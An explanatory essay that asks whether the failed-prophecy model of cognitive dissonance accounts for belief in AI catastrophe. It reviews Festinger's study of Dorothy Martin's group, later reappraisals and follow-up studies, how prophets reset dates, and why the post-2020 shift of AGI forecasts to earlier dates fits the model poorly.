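# Earlier AGI forecasts after 2020 and the failed-prophecy model of AI risk belief

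## What is the failed-prophecy model, and why is it applied to AI risk?

The failed-prophecy model is a theory in social psychology about what happens to a belief after events refute it. Three American psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, proposed it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a flying-saucer group that expected a great flood in December 1954. They argued that people who have committed heavily to a prediction, and who have fellow believers around them, tend to keep the belief after the prediction fails and even to recruit others to it. Some critics now see the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity as a similar prophecy, sustained more by loyalty than by evidence. One difficulty with this comparison is that many forecasts of human-level AI moved earlier after 2020, whereas a group whose predicted date has passed can only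 choose a later one.

### The five conditions

The model rests on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or of acting against a belief. According to Festinger's theory, people reduce this discomfort by changing or reinterpreting one of the things that conflict. For example, someone might quit a job to wait for a flood that doesn't come on the predicted day. Dropping the belief would end the conflict, but they would have to admit that they quit for nothing, so it is easier to find a reason why the flood didn't come.

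Not everyone will take the cheaper way out. In the opening chapter of the 1956 book, which Jon Stone reprinted in his anthology *Expecting Armageddon* (2013), Festinger and his co-authors give five conditions under which they expect fervour to grow after a disconfirmation, meaning the passing of a predicted date, or another clear event, that shows a prediction to be false:

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it bears on how he or she acts.
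2. The believer has taken some important step for its sake that is difficult to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it unequivocally.
4. Undeniable contrary evidence arrives, and the believer recognises it.
5. The believer has social support.

Conviction and commitment make the belief hard to give up, but a clear refutation may well overturn it. Festinger and his colleagues thought that a lone believer would probably give in, while members of a convinced group could support one another. They therefore predicted that such a group would keep its belief and try to persuade outsiders, since every convert seems like further evidence that the belief was right.

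One of their historical cases illustrates the model. Many Anabaptists, members of a radical Protestant movement, expected the existing order to end in 1533. Well-to-do followers made commitments that were hard to undo: they gave their goods to the poor, destroyed their rent-rolls and forgave their debtors. The year passed without the end they expected. They then sent out missionaries for the first time, and in February 1534 one preacher in Amsterdam baptised a hundred people in a day.

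The theory is narrower than its popular use suggests. Festinger and his colleagues confined it to movements that predict a specific event on a given date or within a given period. After the prediction failed, a group would count as keeping its belief if it set a new date, gave up dates altogether, or decided that the event had happened unseen. The theory's five conditions do not determine which of these a group will do, or whether a new date will be earlier or later.

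The failed-prophecy model has nevertheless spread well beyond psychology. Kelly (2025) recounts in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that scholars of new religions adopted it, as did historians who wanted to explain the missionary zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion. Kelly also argues, from newly unsealed papers, that the 1954 group gave up its belief and dissolved. But the model is still readily available to writers who want to explain why other people cling to a prediction of doom.

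### Forecasts of AGI, and fear of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes a range from human-level intelligence, through the ability to do economically relevant kinds of thinking, to a new form of superintelligent life. Two people who give different years for AGI may therefore be using different definitions.

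A timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters usually state it as a median date, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median can differ from the most likely year. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over the decades after, the most likely year is 2027. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%.

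This matters because critics have misunderstood it. Many readers thought *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was predicting AGI in 2027. Its writers then added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, and that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. Ben Landau-Taylor quotes the note in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium.

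The predicted date is also different from the distance to it, which is the number of years between the day of the forecast and the median. Someone who said 2050 in 2020 and still says 2050 in 2026 has kept the same date, though the distance has shrunk from 30 years to 24. Here, a forecast moves earlier or later only when the date itself changes.

Predicting when AGI will arrive is separate from believing that it may bring catastrophe, and people combine the two views in different ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks superintelligence is close and expects it to bring abundance. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone, but he deliberately avoids naming years. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero and worries about a financial crash instead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has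 spent years attacking short timelines, but he wants far more work on safety because he thinks even ten or twenty years would not be long. Palladium's essayist also separates the two views, writing that the people he calls "AI Doomers" contribute more to the argument that superhuman AI is coming soon than to the older argument that it is dangerous.

### Likeness and mechanism

Most writers who describe AI risk in religious terms point out a likeness and make no claim about dissonance. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) lays out a six-part pattern common to stories of the end times: a corrupted present, a prophecy, a period of tribulation, a moment when everything is at stake, a rescue, and a utopia. Thelot then fits talk of AGI to each part, with mass unemployment as the tribulation and the researcher who solves alignment (the problem of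 giving an AI the goals its makers intend) as the rescuer.

Thelot's scheme fits Yudkowsky's forecast less well than it first appears. The prophecy in the scheme is that AI will free people from their mortal bodies, which is what the optimists promise. Yudkowsky forecasts extinction by default and utopia only if alignment works the first time, so the catastrophe is not a step towards paradise. Thelot also concludes from the warnings' resemblance to old stories that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but the essay gives no argument for this. Whether a warning is correct depends on the machines themselves, and it can be correct even if it resembles an old story.

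Scholars of religion have made the comparison for longer and with more care. Robert Geraci wrote about "apocalyptic AI" in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* in 2008, focusing mainly on the hopes of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A reference work on apocalyptic movements now has an entry, CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, which covers both the belief that technology will bring a golden age and the belief that it will end the human race. The entry uses "millenarianism" loosely, for any expected sudden change on that scale, and treats the AI version as secular. A reader can accept this classification without thinking that anyone is protecting a belief from a failed prediction.

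Other critics offer different explanations. Lindsay calls talk of AGI "eschatological" and attributes it to money and position, since AI firms, defence contractors and procurement offices all gain when the technology seems momentous. Marcus criticises the forecasting record in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock, who says this community's predictions have nearly all been wrong and blames a habit of treating politicians as rational players in a game. Hype and bad method can both cause bad forecasts, but neither explanation requires anyone to have experienced a disconfirmation, let alone to have become more convinced after it.

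The dissonance reading makes the stronger claim that commitment and group support sustain AI risk belief whatever the evidence. It can easily be assembled from points that critics make. Landau-Taylor says that people who come to believe in an imminent apocalypse do things like give money to activists, forgo children and stop saving for retirement, which are the kind of steps Festinger's second condition requires. Landau-Taylor also says that some intellectuals come to feel viscerally that the end is near, partly because of their arguments and partly because of ideology and "psychological pressures". The careful ones, he adds, speak only of scenarios and models, so nobody can ever publicly prove them wrong. On this view, the belief rests on a feeling shared by a close-knit group rather than on the charts and expert surveys.

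Even Landau-Taylor, who comes closest to the full reading, disagrees with Festinger about the outcome. He thinks people wait twenty or thirty years for a predicted apocalypse and then drift away, leaving a few holdouts, whereas Festinger and his colleagues expected renewed fervour. The two accounts are compatible only if the 1956 theory applies to the holdouts, who have committed the most and have the closest ties to fellow believers, and not to the wider public that was briefly frightened.

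*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, states the suspicion as a forecast. The writer guesses that by 2028 people will be saying that timelines have turned out a little longer than they thought, but that AGI really is just around the corner. A friend of the writer compared this to an emotional version of a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a sound seems to rise for ever without getting any higher. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus explicitly uses the language of failed prophecy after one of the scenario's creators gives a later date.

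The failed-prophecy reading is weakest on the conditions that concern refutation. Yudkowsky refuses to name a year, so no passing date can refute him. *AI 2027* did name years, but those estimates were revised before 2027 began, and a forecaster who changes an estimate ahead of time has not experienced a failed prophecy. Landau-Taylor would answer that this is the problem, since a belief hedged so well can never fail. He may be right, but Festinger's theory is about beliefs that do get refuted.

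### The puzzle

After 2020, as language models improved, many forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, often by many years. All the complaints above, however, assume that the dates move later, as with the stereotypical failed prophet who keeps postponing the day.

On its face, moving a forecast earlier is a poor way to protect a belief. Someone who moves a median from 2050 to 2035 didn't need to, because 2050 had not arrived and nothing had refuted the original forecast. The change also brings the test fifteen years nearer. A person who wanted to protect the belief from evidence would do better to keep the original date or make it vaguer.

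The obvious alternative is the evidence-tracking reading, which holds that AGI forecasts move mainly because of what people see AI systems do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a first-hand example in *On being wrong about AI*. He used to say that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years, and he considered this radical uncertainty. He later concluded that he had put the burden of proof only on those who expected dramatic change, and had in practice been assuming that things would stay much the same. Aaronson is only one person, but he had been a doubter with no failed prophecy to defend, and any explanation of the earlier forecasts has to account for people like him.

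An essay on the blog New Savanna (2026) points to a difference that may explain why such evidence exists. The Millerites, American Christians who expected the Second Coming in the 1840s, could only wait for it, whereas the people who predict transformation by AI include some of those building it. AGI forecasters can also test this year's systems against last year's, and may find reason to move the date in either direction long before it arrives, while the Millerites had nothing to measure. But critics can use the same difference against the forecasters. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create their AI laboratories. If so, the prophecy helped produce the evidence for it.

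No published source seems to argue that earlier AGI dates are an anomaly for the failed-prophecy model. The argument is an inference, and it assumes that people protecting a belief will postpone its predicted date, which Festinger, Riecken and Schachter never stated. Without that assumption, earlier dates do not contradict their 1956 theory. Earlier dates count against the dissonance reading only if disappointed groups do postpone, and if the people who adopted earlier AGI dates are the same people whose belief the critics set out to explain.

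## Did failed prophecies strengthen belief in the groups that were studied?

The 1956 theory is based largely on one small group, which gathered around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter also discussed older movements such as the Millerites, but they observed Martin's group from the inside. For decades their book was the standard account of what happened in the group.

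### The story in the 1956 book

Martin believed that beings from other planets sent her messages, which she took down by automatic writing, letting a spirit guide her hand. In 1954 she said they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, who ran a discussion group on UFOs and the occult in East Lansing. The three psychologists learned of the prediction from a Chicago newspaper. They and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

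On 20 December the believers waited at Martin's house. They had practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed all the metal from their clothes. Martin repeatedly sent them outside to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she received a message, later known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

According to the book, the believers then began to seek publicity. They had turned most reporters away since a brief bid for attention in August and September, but now they contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope that the aliens would come late. The psychologists wrote that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting". They blamed the group's later dispersal on legal trouble, since Martin had fled Chicago under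 threat of commitment to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children.

### What Kelly found

Kelly's account of the same weeks draws on UFO magazines of the time and a box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. The box contains the researchers' notes and telephone logs. According to Lyman in the Spectator, Festinger's family had ordered it to stay closed for 70 years.

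Kelly argues that the group was recruiting long before the flood date. According to the 1956 book, Charles Laughead sent a letter about the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and apparently none of them printed it. But Kelly found the letter in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called Roundhouse, with an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Martin also wrote down messages that spring instructing her to spread the news, which survive in the papers of the UFO editor Gray Barker. The researchers knew about some of this activity. In notes by Festinger, Schachter and an observer named Doris Bosted, Martin says her job until the cataclysm is to gather in recruits. Festinger and Schachter also described the believers' session with five visiting teenagers as "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

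Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to a great deal of recruiting, but the saucers had already missed one promised pick-up by then, so Festinger could count this as recruiting after a disappointment. Riecken also noted that nobody had gone out looking for converts. The magazine letters and the spring messages are better evidence because they date from months earlier.

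Kelly also points out that the psychologists treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book places this in the quiet period. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the new effort to recruit.

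Most of the evidence that the researchers steered events comes from their own notes. In November, Bosted recorded that the group sat waiting for Riecken, whom Martin called "Brother Henry", and that Martin asked him for a message when he arrived. In December, Riecken wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had had a message to give.

Riecken's and Festinger's notes also describe the night of the failure. Martin first produced a message to explain why no saucer had come. Riecken mocked it, pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had left himself no way back and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and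 started writing the Christmas message.

Kelly concludes that Riecken drove both the speech and the message. Riecken certainly prompted them, and nobody can now know what the believers would have done without him. But Martin had begun to explain the failure away before Riecken intervened. Laughead's reason for continuing to believe, that he had given up too much to stop, is also very close to what Festinger's theory predicts a committed believer will think. The notes make the case poor evidence of how a group behaves when left alone, but the people who were there may still have felt dissonance.

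Other researchers interfered too. Elizabeth Williams, a paid observer, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood. According to Bosted's notes, Martin accepted Williams's arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. The psychologists and their observers made up a third of the membership, according to *Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's news report on Kelly's work. They supplied much of the group's social support, which is one of the theory's five conditions.

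An observer named Marsh Ray joined the group on Christmas Day and reported that it had no leadership and was not recruiting. In 1955 Martin told Barker's magazine, the Saucerian, that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin later taught for decades as Sister Thedra, and Kelly says that none of the 24 books her followers compiled from her teachings defends the flood prophecy or the Christmas message.

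Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted. The case that they stopped believing is an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, because they kept speaking and writing for the audiences most likely to listen. In February 1955, Lillian published an article about the symbols in aliens' footprints in an occult magazine.

Kelly goes further and calls the misrepresentation intentional. The notes show that the psychologists left out important things they knew. Festinger's accounts are also inconsistent with each other. According to the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing were heavily committed, but a year later Festinger wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members "believed completely" in the messages. It is harder to establish whether the three psychologists meant to deceive anyone, and Kelly concedes that nobody knows if they still believed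 their theory by the end.

### The follow-up studies

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first follow-up in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal church whose members expected a nuclear attack because their leader, "Mrs Shepard", had prophesied it. About 135 people went into fallout shelters on 4 July, and 103 of them stayed for 42 days, until she told them to come out. Hardyck and Braden then interviewed them. According to the summary in *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983), the believers remained firm and said that God had been testing their faith, but they did not try to convert anyone, despite many opportunities. Festinger's prediction therefore held for conviction but not for recruiting. Kelly's one-line summary, that the failure produced neither lasting conviction nor recruiting, seems to be wrong about the conviction.

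The study by Balch and colleagues is the most informative of these because they joined the group before the predicted date, openly and with its leader's permission. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a breakaway Baha'i sect and predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5.55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. Roughly 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. The researchers waited with believers in three of the shelters and interviewed 41 of Jensen's followers over the next six months. They judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

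The failure demoralised the sect. In the largest shelter people said almost nothing about the fact that no bombs had fallen, and at about 8.30 that evening a large group went out to dinner. Jensen offered several explanations and some new dates, with little effect. On 16 May he told his followers to teach as they never had before, and brought a box of his books for them to hand out. Nobody took any, although the group had recruited energetically for years.

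Attendance at the sect's regular feasts in Missoula fell from about 80 on the eve of the predicted war to 36 in mid-May and 11 in late September. These figures exaggerate the loss of faith, since some of the 80 were friends and relatives who had never really believed. Six months after the date, only four of the Missoula believers had stopped believing in Jensen. Nearly all the believers outside Montana had stopped, including all those in Arkansas.

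The researchers thought circumstances explained why Jensen's group differed from the other two. Most of Martin's followers were together when the prophecy failed, and Mrs Shepard's shelters had an intercom, so both groups could quickly settle on an explanation. Jensen's followers were scattered and heard his explanations late, by word of mouth. In Martin's group, too, members who faced the failure alone were the most likely to leave. This account is sensible, but it assumes the 1956 book described Martin's group correctly. If Kelly is right, Martin's group also fell apart, and there is less of a difference to explain.

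Two other studies looked at Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times. Zygmunt (1970) reviewed the movement's recruiting, and Singelenberg (1989) studied how a failed prophecy for 1975 affected Dutch members. According to Kelly, both found that failed prophecies harmed recruitment.

None of these studies found the surge in recruiting that the 1956 book led people to expect. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) objects that scholars have reduced Festinger's theory to this one test. The complaint is fair, because the theory also predicts that believers will keep their belief, as Mrs Shepard's followers did.

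### Do groups usually survive?

The best-known argument that groups survive failed prophecies is Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985). Melton wanted to discard the claim about recruiting, but held that groups seldom break up after a failed prediction. He argued that believers come to think the event happened invisibly, on a spiritual level where nobody can check it. They also repair the group by praying together and encouraging one another.

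One of Melton's examples is the Universal Link, a network of mediums and their followers in Europe and America. They expected a cosmic being to reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. When nothing visible happened, a member named Nellie Cain wrote that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she reported ample evidence of a great outpouring of spiritual energy. Melton argues that in such cases a prediction is only one part of a religious group's life, and that members' wider beliefs and friendships can outlast a mistaken date.

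Dawson (1999) reviewed the literature and also concluded that many groups survive, though he warned against relying too heavily on Martin's group. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that this literature suffers from survivorship bias. A group that dissolves within a month may leave almost no members to interview or newsletters to read. Kelly argues that even among the published cases, the most common outcome is that the group ends.

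Kelly's article on Martin summarises some of the rechecks. Of five cases that Melton used, two groups disintegrated at once, a third lost many members, and the fate of a fourth is impossible to verify. Dawson had counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although it was already defunct according to his own source.

The two sides sometimes mean different things by survival. The 1956 book said the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton answers that it has several million members today, meaning the Adventists. Both statements are partly true, because most of the original followers' hopes for particular dates came to nothing, but one branch of the movement became a lasting church.

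Kelly is surely right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown because nobody has a list of all the groups whose prophecies failed. The safest cases are the three here that outsiders were watching before anyone knew the result. Martin's group dissolved, Mrs Shepard's held firm, and Jensen's shrank badly before it slowly began to recruit again. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes how Jensen's sect coped with later failures. Three cases with different outcomes can't establish what usually happens.

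Kelly finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they depend on a leader's private revelations. This agrees with Melton's point about larger bodies of belief. It also fits Missoula, where Jensen's followers turned back to Baha'i teachings more than a century old. People who have other reasons for their faith can keep it after a prediction fails, without becoming more convinced of anything.

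### The laboratory evidence

Cognitive dissonance could be real even if Martin's group was a bad example of it, and much of the evidence for it comes from the laboratory. In the most common type of experiment, called induced compliance, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as a rise in their own tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Those who chose freely can't blame anyone else for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and move their opinions further towards the essay.

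Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They registered their plan in advance and based it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who had only ten people in each condition and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times larger than is usual in social psychology. In the new study, one group chose to write an essay against their own view, a second group was told to write one, and a third chose to write a neutral essay.

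Freedom of choice made no significant difference to the participants' opinions, but those who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay. The lack of a choice effect is a problem for dissonance theory because choice was supposed to separate dissonance from other causes. A simpler explanation is that people who have just thought up arguments for a position may find some of them persuasive. A defender of the theory could answer that the participants who received instructions still felt free enough to experience dissonance, and the main result doesn't rule that out.

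Vaidis and colleagues conclude only that the experiment may not provide robust evidence for the theory. Other dissonance research, such as work on difficult decisions or wasted effort, is separate. *Cognitive dissonance and journalism*, a reply to a New Yorker article on the subject, says that many such studies support the theory. Also, no one in the 39 laboratories had to give up a job or a home for a belief. The replication therefore can't show that dissonance plays no part in failed prophecies, but it does make it harder to defend the 1956 account by saying that laboratory work has confirmed the mechanism anyway.

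### How much can the model bear?

The historian Aaron Gulyas, whom The Debrief interviewed, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and he doesn't think the study's flaws weaken the idea of dissonance as much as Kelly supposes. Kelly agrees that all three kept believing in aliens and later studied psychic messages together in Latin America. But Kelly counts only belief in the flood prophecy, or in the Christmas message that replaced it, as belief that survived disconfirmation.

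Kelly's argument is stronger. The absence of a flood on 21 December showed that Martin's prediction was wrong, but it was little evidence about whether aliens exist, so someone could reasonably stop believing the prediction and still believe in aliens. The Laugheads were also enthusiasts before they met her. Their interest may well have deepened without the failure, and no comparison exists that would show otherwise. But Gulyas has a point about Martin's "recantation". Laughead's remark about spirits being lifted sounds like the kind of reinterpretation Melton describes, and Martin's own statement falls well short of a plain admission of error.

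Likewise, if AGI doesn't arrive by the year a forecaster predicted and the forecaster still thinks it will be dangerous, that alone is not evidence of cognitive dissonance.

Defenders of the theory can also say, as *Cognitive dissonance and journalism* does, that it predicted stronger belief only under its five conditions. But the researchers who observed Jensen's sect judged that it met all five, and its members became less sure and less willing to recruit after the prophecy failed. The conditions are therefore not enough to predict what a group will do, and finding them in a group doesn't show why its members believe.

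Some believers explain away a failed prediction, and some groups stay together afterwards, especially when they have a wider set of beliefs to fall back on. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that failure makes committed groups more certain. Anyone who applies the model to a new group needs to show that a specific prediction failed and that members became more certain or recruited harder as a result. Strong conviction and close friendships aren't enough to show this, since the believers in Missoula had both.

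## Which way do prophets move their dates?

Setting a new date is only one way a group can respond to a failed prophecy. Melton starts from three responses that the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt proposed in 1972. The group may admit that it got the date wrong and choose another date or a vaguer period. It may blame someone, inside or outside the group, for disrupting the timetable. Or it may claim that the event did happen, at least in part.

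Moreland (2014), in *Harold Camping and May 21, 2011*, a thesis about an American radio preacher, sorts the explanations slightly differently. Some believers blame human error, some say the event happened spiritually, where nobody could see it, and others point to a small physical fulfilment. For example, some people who had prepared for computers to fail at the start of 2000 said that a few places did have trouble, and that warnings like theirs had prevented worse.

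Believers may also say that God intervened, either to show mercy or to test their faith. Elizabeth Clare Prophet, who led the Church Universal and Triumphant, used both explanations. Six hundred of her followers moved to Montana and built an underground town to survive a nuclear attack. When 15 March 1990 passed without an attack, she called it a "surprise practice run", and after a later prediction failed, she credited the group's prayers. About a third of the members left.

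Leland Jensen's sect, also in Montana, used at least seven kinds of explanation in the fifteen years after the nuclear war it predicted for 1980 didn't happen, according to Balch and colleagues. Neal Chase, who made all the sect's predictions in the 1990s, distinguished between a prophecy, which comes from God, and a prediction, which a person works out and may get wrong. He still claimed "a 100 percent track record" in 1994, after at least seven failures.

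Nobody knows how often a new date follows a failed one. Melton thinks that groups usually set new dates only for a while and that a spiritual reading of the prophecy lasts longer. Two of the four cases he works through include a new date. In one, Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814, at 64, that she would bear a divine child called Shiloh. She died without a baby. George Turner, one of her followers, said that the child had gone straight to heaven and would return in 1820. When Shiloh didn't appear, Turner lost credibility, and the movement followed John Wroe, who spoke of an indefinite period of testing.

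Two out of four isn't a reliable estimate of the rate, since Melton chose the cases to illustrate the spiritual reading. The survivorship bias that Kelly describes probably makes new dates look more common than they are, because groups that have collapsed don't announce them. Jensen and Chase made twenty predictions between 1979 and 1995, so they make up a large share of any collection of examples.

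### Some sequences of dates

William Miller, a Baptist preacher in the north-eastern United States, read the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as 2,300 years and calculated that Christ would return between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. (Melton gives October 1843 as the first date, which doesn't fit this window.) When that period passed, the Millerites looked to 18 April 1844, and then to 22 October, a date worked out by another preacher, Samuel Snow. Miller eventually confessed his error. Some of his followers chose further dates, including one in 1854, but Melton says that fewer people accepted each new one. Others followed Hiram Edson, who decided that 22 October was the right date, but that Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven that day instead of returning to earth.

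The Jehovah's Witnesses both reinterpreted an old date and set new ones. According to Religion News Service's *When Trumpian Prophecy Fails* (2020), Charles Taze Russell, whose followers gave rise to the Witnesses, prophesied that God's kingdom on earth would be fully established in 1914. The Witnesses later taught that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven that year. Russell's successor, Joseph Rutherford, expected Abraham and other patriarchs to rise from the dead in 1925. According to *Millennial Dusk* (2009), a critical essay on a personal blog, the leaders set various dates between 1920 and 1940, avoided setting any for decades, and began to focus on 1975 in the late 1960s.

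Harold Camping, the preacher in Moreland's thesis, ran a Christian radio network in California. In his 1992 book *1994?*, he predicted that the rapture, when Christ takes believers up to heaven, would come on 6 September 1994. He then moved the date to the middle of September, then to 2 October, and then to 31 March 1995, which he said still fell within 1994 by the Jewish calendar. After those dates passed, he pointed out that the book's title had a question mark. In 2005 he published a new calculation that put the rapture on 21 May 2011.

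Moreland shows that both of Camping's 2011 dates were in the 2005 book, which put the rapture in May and the destruction of the world five months later, on 21 October. When May passed, Camping said that a spiritual judgement had taken place, and he kept the October date. People often mistakenly describe October as a postponement. An essay from Conway Hall, a humanist venue in London, says that Christ was due in May and then, when he didn't come, in October.

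In a more recent case, the dates moved much faster. Joshua Mhlakela, a South African, said that Jesus had told him in a dream that he would come for his church on 23 and 24 September 2025. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) describes how the prediction spread on TikTok. When those days passed, believers online argued that Jesus used the Julian calendar and had meant 7 and 8 October. They later switched to an "Enoch calendar" and moved the dates to 16 and 17 October, according to Patheos' *When the Rapture Didn’t Happen*.

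| Who | Date that passed | Next date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites | 21 March 1844 | 18 April 1844 | 4 weeks |
| Millerites | 18 April 1844 | 22 October 1844 | 6 months |
| Some Millerites | 22 October 1844 | 1854 | about 10 years |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 1914 | 1925 | 11 years |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 1925 | 1975 (with others before 1940) | 50 years |
| Camping | 6 September 1994 | mid-September 1994 | about a week |
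| Camping | mid-September 1994 | 2 October 1994 | about 2 weeks |
| Camping | 2 October 1994 | 31 March 1995 | 6 months |
| Camping | 31 March 1995 | 21 May 2011 | 16 years |
| Mhlakela's believers | 24 September 2025 | 7–8 October 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Mhlakela's believers | 8 October 2025 | 16–17 October 2025 | 8 days |

### Why the next date is always later

In every row the next date is later than the one that passed. Anyone who still expects an event after its predicted date has passed must move the date later. A commuter who thought the bus would come at 8.10, and at 8.15 still thinks it is coming, has done the same.

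The direction of these changes is therefore a matter of arithmetic, not evidence of believers' psychology. Whether they set a new date at all may be such evidence, and perhaps also how far ahead they set it. For Miller's followers and for Camping, the gap between dates grew from weeks to a decade or more. This may be because small corrections, such as a switch of calendar, soon run out, and the next date then needs a new calculation. But this isn't a general rule, since Chase made eighteen predictions in the 1990s, roughly one every four months.

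Prophets can move a date either earlier or later only before it has passed, so only changes made before then could reveal a preference for one direction. The historical record contains few such changes. In one borderline case, Jensen had approved a prediction that a bomb would destroy New York on 4 September 1993, the anniversary of his wife's death. Before that day was over, he was speculating that the true date might be 8 September, the anniversary of her burial.

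In at least two of the sequences, the expected end moved closer to the present when an indefinite "soon" became a definite date. After April 1844 the Millerites were still waiting for Christ but had no agreed date, until Snow persuaded a camp meeting in August that Christ would return on a day about ten weeks away. The Witnesses had gone for decades without a date before their leaders began to talk about 1975. Both dates were based on scripture. Snow matched Christ's return to the Jewish Day of Atonement, while the Witnesses calculated that 6,000 years of human history would end in 1975.

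Nobody in these sequences replaced a date that was still in the future with an earlier one. Few cases are on record, and historians of failed prophecy have more reason to write down a famous failure than a quiet revision. But these prophets' method also made such a change unlikely. If the end comes 2,300 years after 457 BC, a war or earthquake can't make it come sooner, though it could make believers more confident in the calculation.

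### The fall of the Ottoman Empire

Josiah Litch, a Methodist preacher in Miller's movement, gave the Millerites a chance to check their method early. Miller's calculation depended on the rule that a day in prophecy stands for a year in history. In 1838 Litch applied the same rule to two periods in the Book of Revelation and concluded that the Ottoman Empire would fall in August 1840.

One of the periods is five months, or 150 days, which the rule turns into 150 years. The other is "an hour, and a day, and a month, and a year". With a 360-day year and a 30-day month, the year, month and day total 391 days, which become 391 years. The hour is a twenty-fourth of a day, so it becomes 15 days. According to EGW Writings' *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, Litch started from 27 July 1299, the date the historian Edward Gibbon gave for the Ottoman founder's entry into Nicomedia. Adding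 150 years gives 27 July 1449, and adding another 391 years and 15 days gives 11 August 1840.

Litch did name the sign in advance, though later accounts exaggerated his precision. In 1838 he gave only the month. He named the day in a newspaper article of 1 August 1840, which White Estate's *Maranatha* quotes. Yet Ellen White, a founder of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, wrote in an 1888 book that he had named the exact day two years ahead. W. W. Prescott, a fellow Adventist, objected that Litch seemed to have named the day only after the event, and White changed the passage in her 1911 edition, according to EGW Writings' *W. W. Prescott and the 1911 Edition of The Great Controversy*. Prescott was right to doubt the 1888 version, although the newspaper article shows that Litch named the day before the event.

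Litch's prediction was also risky. In a passage on EGW Writings, the early Adventist historian John Loughborough wrote that some fellow believers "trembled with fear" at what would follow if Litch was wrong. They evidently thought a failure would count against them.

The weak point was the judgment that the forecast had come true. White claimed that on the appointed day Turkey accepted the protection of the European powers and so put itself under the control of Christian nations. However, the Sultan had already made his agreement with Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia in July, to protect himself from his rebellious governor in Egypt. The Ottoman Empire lasted until 1922. Someone who had read only the forecast, that Ottoman power would be "broken", would be unlikely to have picked August 1840 as the month it came true. *Josiah Litch's Fake Date*, from a website critical of White, disputes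 that the forecast was fulfilled at all.

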